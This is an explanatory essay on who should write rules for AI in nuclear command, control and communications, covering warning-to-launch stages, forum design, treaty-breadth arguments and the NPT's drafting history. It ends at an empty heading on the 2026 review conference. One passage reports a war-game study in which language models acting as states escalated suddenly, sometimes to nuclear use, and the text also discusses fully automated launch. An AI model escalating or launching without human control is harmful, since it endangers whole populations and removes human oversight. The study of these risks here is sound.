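# Who should take part in drafting rules on military AI and nuclear weapons

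## What is being regulated, and what it means to take part

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks from predicting when an aircraft needs repair to picking out targets, and states have begun to write rules for it. Some of these rules concern whether software may help to warn of a nuclear attack, advise a leader who believes one is under way, or pass on an order to fire nuclear weapons. Nine states have nuclear weapons, though Israel has never confirmed that it does. A mistake by any of them could harm people in other states, and people outside government have much of the knowledge about AI. States therefore disagree about who should write the rules: the nuclear-armed states alone, all states, or all states together with international organisations, scientists and companies.

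The nine nuclear-armed states held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). Between 2,100 and 2,200 of these were on missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. No law requires these states to keep a human in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Cortino and Murphy (2026) point out in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*.

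### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, computers, links and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit orders. The American system is the best documented. It has some 250 parts, added piecemeal over decades, and must meet two competing demands: a launch order from the president must always get through, and a weapon must never go off without one.

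The process begins when satellites detect the heat of a rising missile, within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars then follow its path. Simple AI is already used at this stage. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes rule-based software that recognises a launch, calculates the trajectory and passes the result to human operators to confirm. It also describes Pathfinder, a tool at the joint American and Canadian air defence command that merges data from more than 300 sensors into one picture.

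Next, officers assess whether the signals amount to an attack. American practice requires two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Machine learning could help classify doubtful signals. It could also weaken the safeguard if one model merges the radar and infrared data before anyone looks at them, because a single error can then corrupt both.

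The decision belongs to the president, who confers with advisers if there is time. AI could summarise intelligence, predict an opponent's next move or draw up options. Command posts then send the order to missile silos, submarines and bombers by landline, satellite and aircraft, and software could check the message or route it around damaged links. Crews then execute the order. AI might also be used at this stage, in a missile's guidance or in an uncrewed vehicle that carries a warhead, such as the Poseidon torpedo that Russia is reportedly developing.

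All of these uses can leave people between the warning and the launch. With automated launch, software would go from detection to firing without any human action. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) report in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that experts think no such nuclear system is in operation yet. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI in NC3 today mostly does support work, such as maintenance forecasts, training simulators and routine monitoring. According to the European Leadership Network (2025), a think tank, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty seem to agree that nuclear decisions must rest with people, though they have not put this in a joint text.

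The hard drafting question is how far back from the launch decision human control should reach. American policy since 2022 has kept a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision. The 2024 joint statement by the American and Chinese presidents covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Replacing the officers who assess a warning with a model would arguably break the American policy without violating the joint statement.

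### Wrong answers and too little time

One fear is that AI might report an attack that is not happening (a false positive) or miss one that is (a false negative). Older technology produced a false positive in 1983, when Oko, the Soviet Union's partly automated warning system, reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it had malfunctioned. Machine learning adds further problems because there have been very few nuclear crises to train a model on, an enemy could corrupt the training data, and operators often cannot trace how a model reached its answer.

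Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have done badly in some simulated crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which five of them played states in a war game, choosing among 27 set actions, from negotiating to starting a conflict, over 14 simulated days. All five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes nuclear. These results are a reason for caution about using such models as advisers, but they are weaker evidence about current NC3, where the AI in use is mostly narrow software. The models tested are also several generations old by now.

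The other fear is that leaders will have too little time to think. They have only the part of a missile's flight that is not taken up by detecting it, assessing it and sending the order. An intercontinental missile takes less than 30 minutes to reach the United States. Between neighbours, the time can be much shorter. When India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan in May 2025, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether any carried a nuclear warhead, according to an adviser to its prime minister.

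AI could in principle give officials more time to decide by speeding up detection and assessment. But the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) noted that the assumptions behind the push for AI in NC3, about decision time and about stability, remained untested. Each side may respond to faster machines by planning for faster responses, which would use up the minutes gained. Officials may also show automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion as if it were one's own judgement, and if they do, they exercise little control even when they have time to decide.

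### The parties

The term "nuclear-weapon states" refers to the five countries recognised as such by the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which are the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. The term "nuclear-armed states" also includes India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. A forum based on the treaty leaves out these four, and so excludes both sides of the India–Pakistan case, where decision-makers have the least time for judgement.

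Umbrella states have no nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's for their defence. Most NATO members are umbrella states, as are Japan, South Korea and Australia. They do not decide on a launch, but some host equipment that the ally's nuclear forces rely on. For example, one of the American warning radars is in Greenland, which belongs to Denmark.

The remaining non-nuclear states, well over a hundred of them, are not under a nuclear umbrella, but they are not all bystanders. Ukraine is one of these states, and Su and colleagues report that its AI-guided drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites in 2024 and 2025. A rule against attacking NC3 with AI would have to bind states like Ukraine to be of much use.

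Stakeholders are the participants other than states. The United Nations convenes many of the meetings. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which watches over the laws of war, comments on drafts and suggests wording. Scientists know what the systems can and cannot do, and campaign groups press for limits. Companies build the models, and a handful of firms and countries hold most of the computing power needed to train them. Some firms already work with nuclear institutions. OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, work with the Los Alamos weapons laboratory on reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials.

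### What a seat at the table gives

"Taking part" covers at least eight powers, and a party can have some without the rest. It may attend a meeting without a right to speak, or speak without a right to propose text. Somebody holds the pen, which means keeping the master draft and deciding which proposals go into it. Some parties can vote, and some can block a text single-handedly. Once a treaty exists, states ratify it, which means they formally accept it as binding, often after a vote in parliament. Someone may also have the power to check compliance by inspecting or demanding information.

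An organisation can propose wording for rules without having a vote on them, as the Red Cross did at the 2025 Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. States disagreed over whether their text should cover only "lethal" systems. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word, and most others wanted to remove it. The Red Cross suggested a compromise that states had failed to find, which was to clarify that a weapon does not fall outside the text merely because it does not kill. The idea won wide support, at first even from Israel and the United States (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). But the Red Cross had no power to make states adopt it, and any state party could have blocked it.

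People who do not represent states can also do the drafting. The Dutch government launched GC REAIM, a commission on military AI whose experts wrote *Responsible by Design* (2025). Ministries of six governments commented on the drafts, but only the chair and commissioners are responsible for the text. The report is advisory, and governments are more willing to let others draft a text that cannot bind them.

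A formal right to take part may also be of little use in practice. Every state keeps a mission to the UN in New York, but not every state keeps one in Geneva, where the autonomous weapons talks take place. A small country with full rights in those talks may therefore have nobody to send.

### Texts, decision rules and legitimacy

A treaty creates binding legal duties, but only for the states that ratify it. Political declarations, codes of conduct and most resolutions of the UN General Assembly are non-binding. They may still have some effect, because critics can hold a government to wording it endorsed and later negotiators can reuse that wording. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a sequence for military AI, starting with shared principles, then adding voluntary norms, and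 perhaps building firmer instruments on that foundation.

Under a consensus rule, any participating state can block a text. Under majority rule, a text can pass despite objections. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, and the five included the United States and Russia, which together own almost 86 per cent of the world's nuclear warheads. A looser arrangement requires no collective decision. A host circulates a text and each government chooses whether to endorse it. Two summits on military AI worked this way, and Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, counts 58 states that endorsed the first text and 63 that endorsed the second, with China and India endorsing neither.

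Majority rule threatens an outvoted state less than it may seem to. A majority can decide a treaty's text, but the treaty binds only the states that choose to ratify it. A majority can write an excellent treaty on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) that binds none of the states that have such systems.

A rule is legitimate if it gives those it addresses or affects a reason to accept it. The reason may be that they had a say, on decent terms, in making the rule, or that the rule does what they need it to do. Suppose the nine nuclear-armed states agreed in private that no AI would ever recommend a launch, and all nine kept their word. People in Chile or Kenya would have good reason to welcome the rule, although nobody had consulted their governments. Now suppose that 180 states debated a ban on AI in NC3 for a year, on equal terms, and that the nine left their seats empty. The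 nine could hardly call the procedure unfair, but nothing about their nuclear forces would have changed.

The example assumes away a weakness in the private deal. Outsiders can tell whether they had a say, but they cannot easily tell whether nine secretive governments are keeping a promise about software inside their most closely guarded systems. Kristensen and Korda find that these governments are becoming less open about their arsenals overall. An argument based on good results therefore depends heavily on the power to check compliance, which outsiders to such a deal would lack.

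The forums below divide these powers very differently. The table includes two bodies of scientists because experts sometimes shape a text before governments negotiate it.

| Forum | Who may attend | Who decides | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty talks, 1965–68 | Members of an 18-nation committee (France stayed away), then all UN members in the General Assembly | The United States and the Soviet Union held the pen; other states sought amendments | Assembly vote to commend the text, then ratification by each state |
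| United States–China statement, 2024 | The two governments | The two presidents | Both must agree; non-binding |
| General Assembly, including resolution 80/23 on AI in NC3 | All UN members, with observers | UN members | Majority vote; non-binding |
| Conferences on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons | All states at the negotiation; since then parties, with other states and organisations as observers | Participating states in 2017; parties since then | Two-thirds vote if consensus fails; the treaty binds those that ratify |
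| Military AI summits (REAIM) | Governments, companies, academics and campaign groups | Each government for itself | Voluntary endorsement; non-binding |
| United States declaration on military AI, 2023 | States willing to endorse it | The United States led the drafting; each state decides whether to join | Voluntary endorsement; non-binding |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, with observers such as the Red Cross | The parties | Consensus |
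| UN exchanges on military AI, 2026 | All UN members and observer states, international organisations, the Red Cross, academics, campaign groups and companies | Nobody: the mandate is to share views | No decision |
| Test-ban expert groups of the Cold War | Scientists whom governments named | The experts on their findings, governments on any treaty | Agreed reports |
| UN scientific panel on AI, civilian uses only | 40 members whom the General Assembly appoints | The members on their reports | Findings only; states need not act on them |

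## The arguments for and against letting more parties in

The arguments for including more parties support different levels of participation. A reason to hear a party's views is not enough to justify giving it a vote, let alone a veto. Similarly, some arguments for keeping the group small show that the nuclear-armed states must take part, without settling whether others may join them.

### The people a nuclear war would harm

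Under the all-affected principle, everyone whom a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, traces the idea to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all". For AI in NC3 the argument goes like this:

1. Everyone whom a decision seriously affects should have a say in it.
2. A nuclear war would do serious harm in nearly every country.
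3. Rules on AI in NC3 make such a war more or less likely.
4. So people in nearly every country should have a say in those rules.

The evidence for the second premise is largely about famine. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would dim the sun for years and ruin harvests far from the fighting. In models of climate, crops and fisheries published in 2022, more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. If 250 warheads of 100 kilotons each hit Indian and Pakistani cities, they would kill about 127 million people directly, and about 2.1 billion would have no food by the end of the second year. The famine estimates assume that countries stop trading food and that farmers do not switch to hardier crops.

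The exact figures are uncertain. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) concluded that gaps in data and models rule out precise forecasts, with especially large uncertainty about how cities would burn and how people would react. But the argument for including more parties depends only on the weaker claim that the harm would spread far beyond the countries at war. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* notes that even if every American and Russian could vote on a nuclear war, about 6 per cent of humanity would have a say.

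Philosophers have mostly attacked the first premise. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* examines whether there is any reason why being affected should give someone a right to take part. It considers self-government, welfare, equal relations, fairness and the protection of people's interests, and finds that none of them provides one. A private deal among the nuclear-armed states, like the one imagined earlier, could protect Kenyans' interests without giving them a say.

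A rival principle gives a say to those whom a rule binds. Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* treats the two principles as the leading candidates, but concludes that neither works for every kind of decision. The rival principle favours the nuclear-armed states, because a rule on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would mostly bind them. But it fits this decision poorly, since a nuclear winter would affect Kenyans whether or not Kenya had signed the agreement.

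A more familiar complaint is that the all-affected principle includes too many people. Nobody knows whom a decision will affect until it is made, so the political theorist Robert Goodin argued for including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that this is the only coherent reading, but objects that the principle then fails to set a boundary around the people entitled to decide, which was its purpose. This is a serious problem for most decisions but matters much less for nuclear war, which puts nearly everyone at risk.

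Even if the argument works, it does not settle how much say each party should get. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, notes that some defenders of the principle want everyone affected to have an equal chance to take part, while others want influence in proportion to what each person has at stake. Neither version matches a vote in the General Assembly, which gives seats to governments rather than people and counts Tuvalu as much as India. The principle is a decent reason to let outsiders speak and propose text, but a much weaker reason to let each government block it.

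### What outsiders notice

The next argument for letting more parties in is that a broader drafting group should cover more of the dangers. A government that owns nuclear weapons looks hard for faults that would leave it unable to respond to an attack, but it has less reason to look for harms to other people. The argument depends on outsiders looking for the dangers that these governments overlook.

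Scientists working independently of governments showed that fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests was harming people. According to an opinion piece at Common Dreams, their findings helped build support for the 1963 treaty that moved tests underground. Scientists have also warned about nuclear winter since the 1980s.

Fallout can reach other countries, but those countries cannot see the software inside a command post. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) points out that states keep quiet about how far they have integrated AI because they want an advantage over their adversaries. Outsiders may therefore write rules based on wrong guesses about the systems. However, many of the relevant faults are general, and researchers can study them without a security clearance. They can test whether a language model escalates in a war game, or work out that faster warning could shorten the time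 for a decision.

However, the fallout example is weaker evidence for a seat than it first appears, because those scientists influenced the treaty by publishing. Scientists inside the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, predicted the nuclear arms race in the Franck report, but it happened anyway. This history mostly supports creating a reliable way to get evidence to the people drafting the rules, which is different from granting a vote.

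### Rules that states helped to write

A state that helps write a rule has a chance to fit it to its own laws and forces. Its diplomats have defended the text at home, and it cannot easily dismiss the rule as something foreigners imposed. It will therefore probably follow the rule more faithfully than one written by others.

But states may comply with such rules because they made sure the rules required nothing of them. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, quote an account of the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement against marine pollution, according to which members reached consensus by removing every meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution then increased. We could learn very little from a high rate of compliance with a text like that.

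Still, states that help draft a demanding rule can make it easier to keep, for instance by changing the timetable or adding help for poorer members. Telling the two effects apart requires looking for states that made a difficult change after helping to write the text. The argument is also narrower than its supporters sometimes suppose. It supports including whoever must comply, which for launch decisions means the nuclear-armed states, and it supports including Chile only if Chile will have duties as well.

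### A norm that reaches non-members

Supporters of a broad treaty reply that it could restrain the states that own the weapons even if those states refuse to join. If most of the world treats a practice as unacceptable, a government that continues it harms its reputation and creates friction with its allies, and some governments will decide that the practice is not worth the damage.

Supporters of letting more parties in usually cite the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Consensus talks in Geneva had produced only restrictions on mines, so Canada and other willing governments negotiated a ban outside those talks, working closely with campaign groups. More than 120 states signed it in December 1997, fourteen months after Canada called for it. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined.

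Several of these non-members nevertheless changed their behaviour. The United States laid mines on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War and has hardly used them since. The legal trade in mines also almost disappeared. Some of this would have happened without the treaty, since the United States suspended its exports in 1992, five years before the treaty opened for signature. The campaign against mines was already under way by then, so the change may owe more to the norm against mines than to the treaty that formalised it.

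The evidence on the other side has grown. India and Pakistan laid mines along their border during the crisis of 2001–02. Russia has laid them widely in Ukraine since 2022, and in 2024 the United States decided to supply some to Ukraine, which is a party to the mine ban treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all worried about Russia, have left the treaty. The norm against mines seems to have had less effect on states that feared an invasion than on those that could do without mines.

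That is discouraging for NC3, because a state would be most tempted to rely on AI when it feared a nuclear attack. Mines also leave evidence in the ground and in hospitals, while a breach of a rule on warning software could stay hidden. The mine ban therefore shows that a norm can reach non-members, but under conditions that mostly don't hold for NC3.

### The owners' case for a small room

The simplest argument against letting more parties in is that only states with nuclear weapons can carry out the rules. States without them would be voting for duties that fall on others. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear-weapon state opposed General Assembly resolution 80/23 or abstained. This is an old dispute in diplomacy. The Carnegie Endowment's *Four Contending U.S. Approaches to Multilateralism* (2023) identifies legitimacy as the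 core virtue of working through the UN and other universal bodies, and capability as the core virtue of a "concert" of major powers.

The premise implies that the owners must agree, not that everyone else must leave. Others would also have something to carry out. Denmark hosts an American warning radar, Ukraine has attacked Russian warning radars, and companies supply the AI models. A stronger version of the argument is that each new party brings its own demands, and at some point the owners will walk out. Whether they will is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on whether the newcomers can block decisions or only speak.

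Secrecy is another reason to keep the group small. Negotiators cannot write a detailed limit on warning software without some idea of what the software does, and each additional delegation could pass that information on. But nuclear-armed states most fear disclosure to their nuclear-armed rivals, who would be in the small group anyway. For the United States, for example, the main risk in Chile learning how it merges radar data is that Chile might tell Russia.

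Defenders of talks between few parties may reply that rivals can trade disclosures one for one and stop as soon as the other side does, whereas a country without nuclear weapons, such as Chile, has no nuclear secrets to offer in return. This seems right for inspections and technical exchanges, but it is less convincing for a rule that a person must make any decision to launch, because anyone could draft that rule without learning any secrets.

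Adding parties can also slow negotiations, because there are more relationships to manage. Two parties have one, nine have 36, and the 193 members of the UN have 18,528. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes large global forums as facing a crisis of effectiveness, and AI changes so quickly that slow negotiators could finish a rule for systems nobody uses any more. The mine ban was negotiated quickly despite its many parties, partly because the governments most attached to mines stayed out and had no power to delay it. The number of parties probably matters less than who can block the text.

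A long membership list can also overstate how many members participate. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) reports that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the main international efforts on AI governance. It also finds that states keep the final decisions even where companies and campaign groups attend. Adding stakeholders therefore lets more parties speak without giving more of them a veto, but their presence alone should not be expected to change the outcome.

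### Depth against breadth

The objection with the most theory behind it is that wide membership weakens an agreement's content. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argued that this is why many international organisations start small. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates their reasoning with eleven states, numbered from the most willing to cooperate to the least. The members vote on a single policy, and under majority rule the member in the middle gets its way. That is state 6 if all eleven join, but if only states 1 to 5 join, it is state 3, and the policy is stricter.

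For a simpler case, take five states that are discussing limits on AI in NC3. On a scale where 0 means no limit and 10 means no AI at all, state A will accept a rule up to strictness 2, B up to 4, C up to 6, D up to 8 and E up to 10. A common rule can then have these effects:

| Strictness of the rule | States that accept it | Strictness × number of states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 10 |
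| 4 | B, C, D, E | 16 |
| 6 | C, D, E | 18 |
| 8 | D, E | 16 |
| 10 | E | 10 |

Under consensus the result is 2, because A will block anything higher. Majority voting would let C, D and E pass a rule of 6, but A and B could decline to ratify it. A rule of 6 with only those three members scores highest on the crude measure in the last column.

The measure treats all five states as equally dangerous, however. If A has the warning system most likely to fail in a crisis, a rule of 6 without A does not reduce the main danger, and a limit of 2 that includes A may be worth more. If A's restraint counts *w* times as much as any other state's, the rule that all five accept scores 2 × (*w* + 4), which exceeds the stricter rule's 18 when *w* is greater than 5. Weights of that size are plausible, since the United States and Russia own most of the world's warheads.

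Gilligan argues that C, D and E need not loosen their own limits to bring A in, because the trade-off arises only if all members must adopt the same policy. A treaty could hold A to 2, B to 4, C to 6, D to 8 and E to 10, for a total of 30, which is well above anything in the table. He cites the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which did not require all members to reach the same level of emissions. He contrasts these with European monetary union, where members share one money supply and governments did argue over leaving some states out until they were ready.

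Gilligan also builds a formal model in which adding a reluctant state can make the other members do more. One state proposes a treaty that sets a separate pollution limit for each state it invites. In his numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four cuts the total to about 3.5, and a treaty among all five cuts it to about 2.2. Under the larger treaty, the heavy polluter still emits 1.34 units, far more than any other state. But the three members other than the proposer and the heavy polluter value its cut enough to accept limits of 0.11 each, instead of the 0.33 set by the smaller treaty.

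The result depends on the assumption that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts it, which matters a great deal for nuclear weapons. In the model, the heavy polluter would be better off outside the treaty, benefiting from everyone else's cuts, and signs only because refusing would prolong the bargaining. Gilligan acknowledges this as a limitation. Real states can stay out while the others go ahead, as the non-members of the mine ban did.

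Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that tailoring agreements to each state multiplies the work of making them. Some rules also cannot vary by degree, such as whether a machine may decide to launch nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine the United States accepting a prohibition from which Russia was exempt. Duties to test software, publish a policy or give notice of changes could vary much more easily. Gilligan's reply therefore probably works for these supporting duties but not for the central prohibition.

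Data on existing treaties do not clearly support either side. Bernauer and colleagues examined more than 200 global environmental treaties and found that specific obligations reduced the number of states that ratified. Monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect, while offers of assistance and procedures for settling disputes raised participation. These findings slightly favor letting more parties in. But the data cover only treaties that governments concluded, so the hardest negotiations may be missing, and environmental inspections are much less intrusive than inspections of nuclear command posts.

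### Starting small and widening later

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom concluded from this trade-off that it is better to begin with the states that want the most and let others in later. In the example above, C, D and E would agree on a rule of 6 and admit B only once it was willing to accept 6 too. Had they let B in at the start and required consensus, the rule would have dropped to 4. B might come to accept 6 because it sees that the rule does not harm members, or because members get something that outsiders do not, such as help with testing.

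Research on trade agreements offers some support for this. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that large groups reach shallower agreements the first time they negotiate because their members want different things. They expect this trade-off to disappear in follow-up agreements.

This arrangement disadvantages latecomers, who can join or stay out, but only after the founders have chosen the definitions, the exceptions and the amendment procedure. Gilligan's model gives a rough idea of how much the drafter gains. In a version with five identical states, the proposer ends up with a pollution limit of about 0.49 and the others with 0.25 each, so the proposer may pollute almost twice as much as any other state. Founders could reduce the disadvantage by promising to reopen the text when new members arrive, but this would bring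 back the risk of dilution.

The strategy also assumes that the states that go first are the most willing to accept limits. A process that started with the United States and Russia, or with the United States and China, would start with the states that matter most, but these may well be the ones that will accept least. Their rule might start at 2. Widening the process would then bring in states that wanted more, though it is unclear whether they could tighten a text they had not written.

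### Claims to test

These arguments lead to five claims that the record of actual forums can support or undermine.

1. **Nuclear-armed states change their practice only under rules they helped to write.** A government that altered its policy on NC3 because of a text it had opposed or ignored would count against this.
2. **Outsiders add substance.** If the claim is right, some protections in the final texts should come from non-nuclear states or stakeholders, as when non-nuclear states bargained over the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s. If outsiders' proposals regularly vanish before adoption, it is wrong.
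3. **The power to block weakens a text more than the number of participants does.** Large forums that decide by majority or by voluntary endorsement should then produce more demanding texts than forums of similar size that need consensus. A specific and demanding text from the consensus-bound Geneva talks on autonomous weapons would be evidence against it.
4. **Different obligations for different states allow a wide membership without weak content.** The claim fails if reluctant states stay away even when the terms ask less of them, or if the keener states loosen their own commitments to match.
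5. **A text that starts with a few states spreads only if latecomers can change it or get something for joining.** Many states signing up to a finished text, with no say in it and no benefit from it, would show that founders can safely write the rules alone.

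## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: a text by two nuclear powers that others amended

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 forbids most states from having nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the drafts, but they let other governments change the text because they needed the signatures of countries that could have built a bomb and the votes of many that could not. Those changes are a good test of the claim that outsiders add substance.

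### From an Irish resolution to two identical drafts

Ireland had pressed for limits on the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN since 1958. In December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution that outlined the core of the later treaty. States with nuclear weapons would not give others control of them, or the information needed to make them, and states without them would not make or acquire any. The resolution did not require the nuclear powers to give up any weapons they already had.

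The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament began work in Geneva in March 1962. Five members came from NATO, five from the Warsaw Pact (the Soviet Union's alliance) and eight from neither: Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. France never took its seat. The American and Soviet delegates co-chaired the committee, which gave them control of the master draft.

Each superpower proposed its own treaty in 1965, and they disagreed mainly about West Germany. The United States was considering a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several allies, and the Soviet Union wanted a treaty that would rule it out. While they argued, the eight non-aligned members drafted a set of principles, which the General Assembly adopted in November 1965 by 93 votes to none, with 5 abstentions. The principles called for a treaty that had no loopholes, balanced the duties of nuclear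 and non-nuclear states, was a step towards disarmament, included workable means of making it effective, and left regions free to ban nuclear weapons from their territory. They were not binding, but critics could judge every later draft against them.

The two governments broke the deadlock in private. The United States dropped its plan for the fleet, and by the end of 1966 the two sides had largely settled on a ban on transferring nuclear weapons or control over them. The ban did not mention American weapons that stayed under American control in allied countries. On 24 August 1967 the two governments submitted separate but identical drafts. Article III, on inspection, was blank because they had not agreed who would inspect Western Europe.

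### What the other governments changed

The two chairs presented revised drafts in January and March 1968. After a month of debate in the General Assembly, they presented a last set of changes on 31 May. The table compares the 1967 draft with the final treaty. It leaves out Articles IX and XI, which mostly cover signature, entry into force and languages.

| Final article | August 1967 draft | Final text | Who pressed for the change |
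|---|---|---|---|
| I. Transfer | Nuclear-weapon states may not hand over nuclear weapons or help others make them | Same | Nobody succeeded in changing it |
| II. Acquisition | Other states may not receive or make them | Same | Nobody succeeded in changing it |
| III. Inspection | Blank | Non-nuclear states accept international inspection of their peaceful nuclear material, singly or in groups | Sweden offered a text; West Germany, Italy and their neighbours wanted the group option |
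| IV. Peaceful technology | A right to use nuclear energy and to share in information | Adds a duty to help others, with regard for developing areas | Mexico, then other states in the Assembly |
| V. Peaceful explosions | A statement of intent in the preamble | A duty to share the benefits cheaply | Mexico and Nigeria |
| VI. Disarmament | A statement of intent in the preamble | A duty to negotiate "in good faith" | Mexico; Sweden added "at an early date" |
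| VII. Regional bans | A mention in the preamble | An article protecting them | Mexico |
| VIII. Amendment | A qualified majority could bind every party | Amendments bind only states that ratify them | Several non-nuclear states |
| VIII. Review | One conference after five years | Further conferences every five years if a majority asks | Sweden |
| X. Duration | Unlimited | A conference after 25 years decides on extension | Italy, with West German support |

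West Germany perhaps had more influence than any other non-nuclear state, although it had no seat on the committee and did not belong to the UN. Moscow wanted the treaty largely to bind West Germany, so a text that West Germany refused to sign would have been of little use to it. West Germany and its neighbours already had a common inspectorate for civilian nuclear plants, Euratom, and did not want to replace it. A compromise let them deal as a group with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites.

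Sweden and India could also have built a bomb. Sweden had done weapons research for years. India had a plutonium plant, and its hostile neighbour China had tested its first bomb in 1964. Mexico had no such option, and its influence came from the treaty it had just brokered to keep nuclear weapons out of Latin America and from the region's votes in the General Assembly, where the superpowers wanted a large majority.

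Yet Mexico did better than India, probably because it asked the superpowers to give up less. In September 1967 it proposed the changes that became Articles IV to VII, and the superpowers accepted a version of each. The treaty does not require them to stop making material for weapons, as India and Sweden wanted, or to end all nuclear tests, as Sweden also wanted.

The two chairs accepted Mexico's proposal for a disarmament article but weakened it. Mexico's version obliged each nuclear-weapon state to negotiate, "with all speed and perseverance", a ban on all tests, an end to weapons production and the elimination of stockpiles. The chairs kept the duty to negotiate but deleted the list of subjects. They also extended the duty to every party, so that Mexico owed disarmament talks as much as the United States did. Sweden's phrase "at an early date" is the closest the article comes to a deadline.

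Non-nuclear states also wanted protection in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. Egypt and others asked for a promise that nobody would use nuclear weapons against them. The Soviet Union offered one that excluded countries with such weapons on their soil, which meant West Germany, and the United States would not accept it. Instead, the Security Council adopted a resolution in June 1968 that welcomed the intention of some nuclear powers to help a victim of nuclear attack. The resolution did not forbid such an attack, and any permanent member could veto the help.

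The committee never voted on the treaty. Its chairs sent their draft to New York, where the General Assembly commended the final version on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against, and the 21 countries that abstained included Argentina, Brazil, France and India. India had sat on the committee for six years and disliked the result, but it had no right to stop the others.

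### What the bargain produced

The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Nine states have nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Alliances, cost and American pressure partly explain why fewer states have them than he feared. But setting different obligations for different states made a nearly universal treaty possible, as Gilligan's argument about tailored obligations would predict.

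China and France had no part in the drafting but joined in 1992. Joining required little change from them, because the treaty counts any state that tested a bomb before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state. South Africa is harder to reconcile with the claim that nuclear-armed states change their practice only under rules they helped to write. It dismantled six bombs and then joined in 1991, although the end of the war in Angola and the coming end of apartheid gave it other reasons to disarm. India never joined, despite taking part in the talks for years. Israel and Pakistan never joined either, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

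The treaty's lack of security guarantees mattered later. Ukraine joined in 1994 and gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Those assurances did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine when Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

The older grievance is about disarmament. The superpowers' arsenals kept growing for almost two decades after 1968, to a peak of around 70,000 warheads, before the cuts of the late Cold War and the 1990s. Italy's 25-year clause gave the other parties leverage in 1995, when they could have let the treaty lapse. They agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for firmer reviews, a target date for a test-ban treaty and a resolution on the Middle East, and they have had no comparable leverage since.

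The parties still disagree over the wording of Article VI. In May 2026 they discussed a draft that called the NPT the cornerstone of the "nuclear disarmament and nonproliferation regime". According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026), Russia proposed deleting "disarmament", arguing that Article VI mentions nuclear disarmament only in the context of general disarmament. China agreed, while Mexico and South Africa wanted to keep the word. Mexico was in effect defending the article it had proposed in 1967 against a reading that the superpowers' edits had made easier.

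### AI at the 2026 review conference

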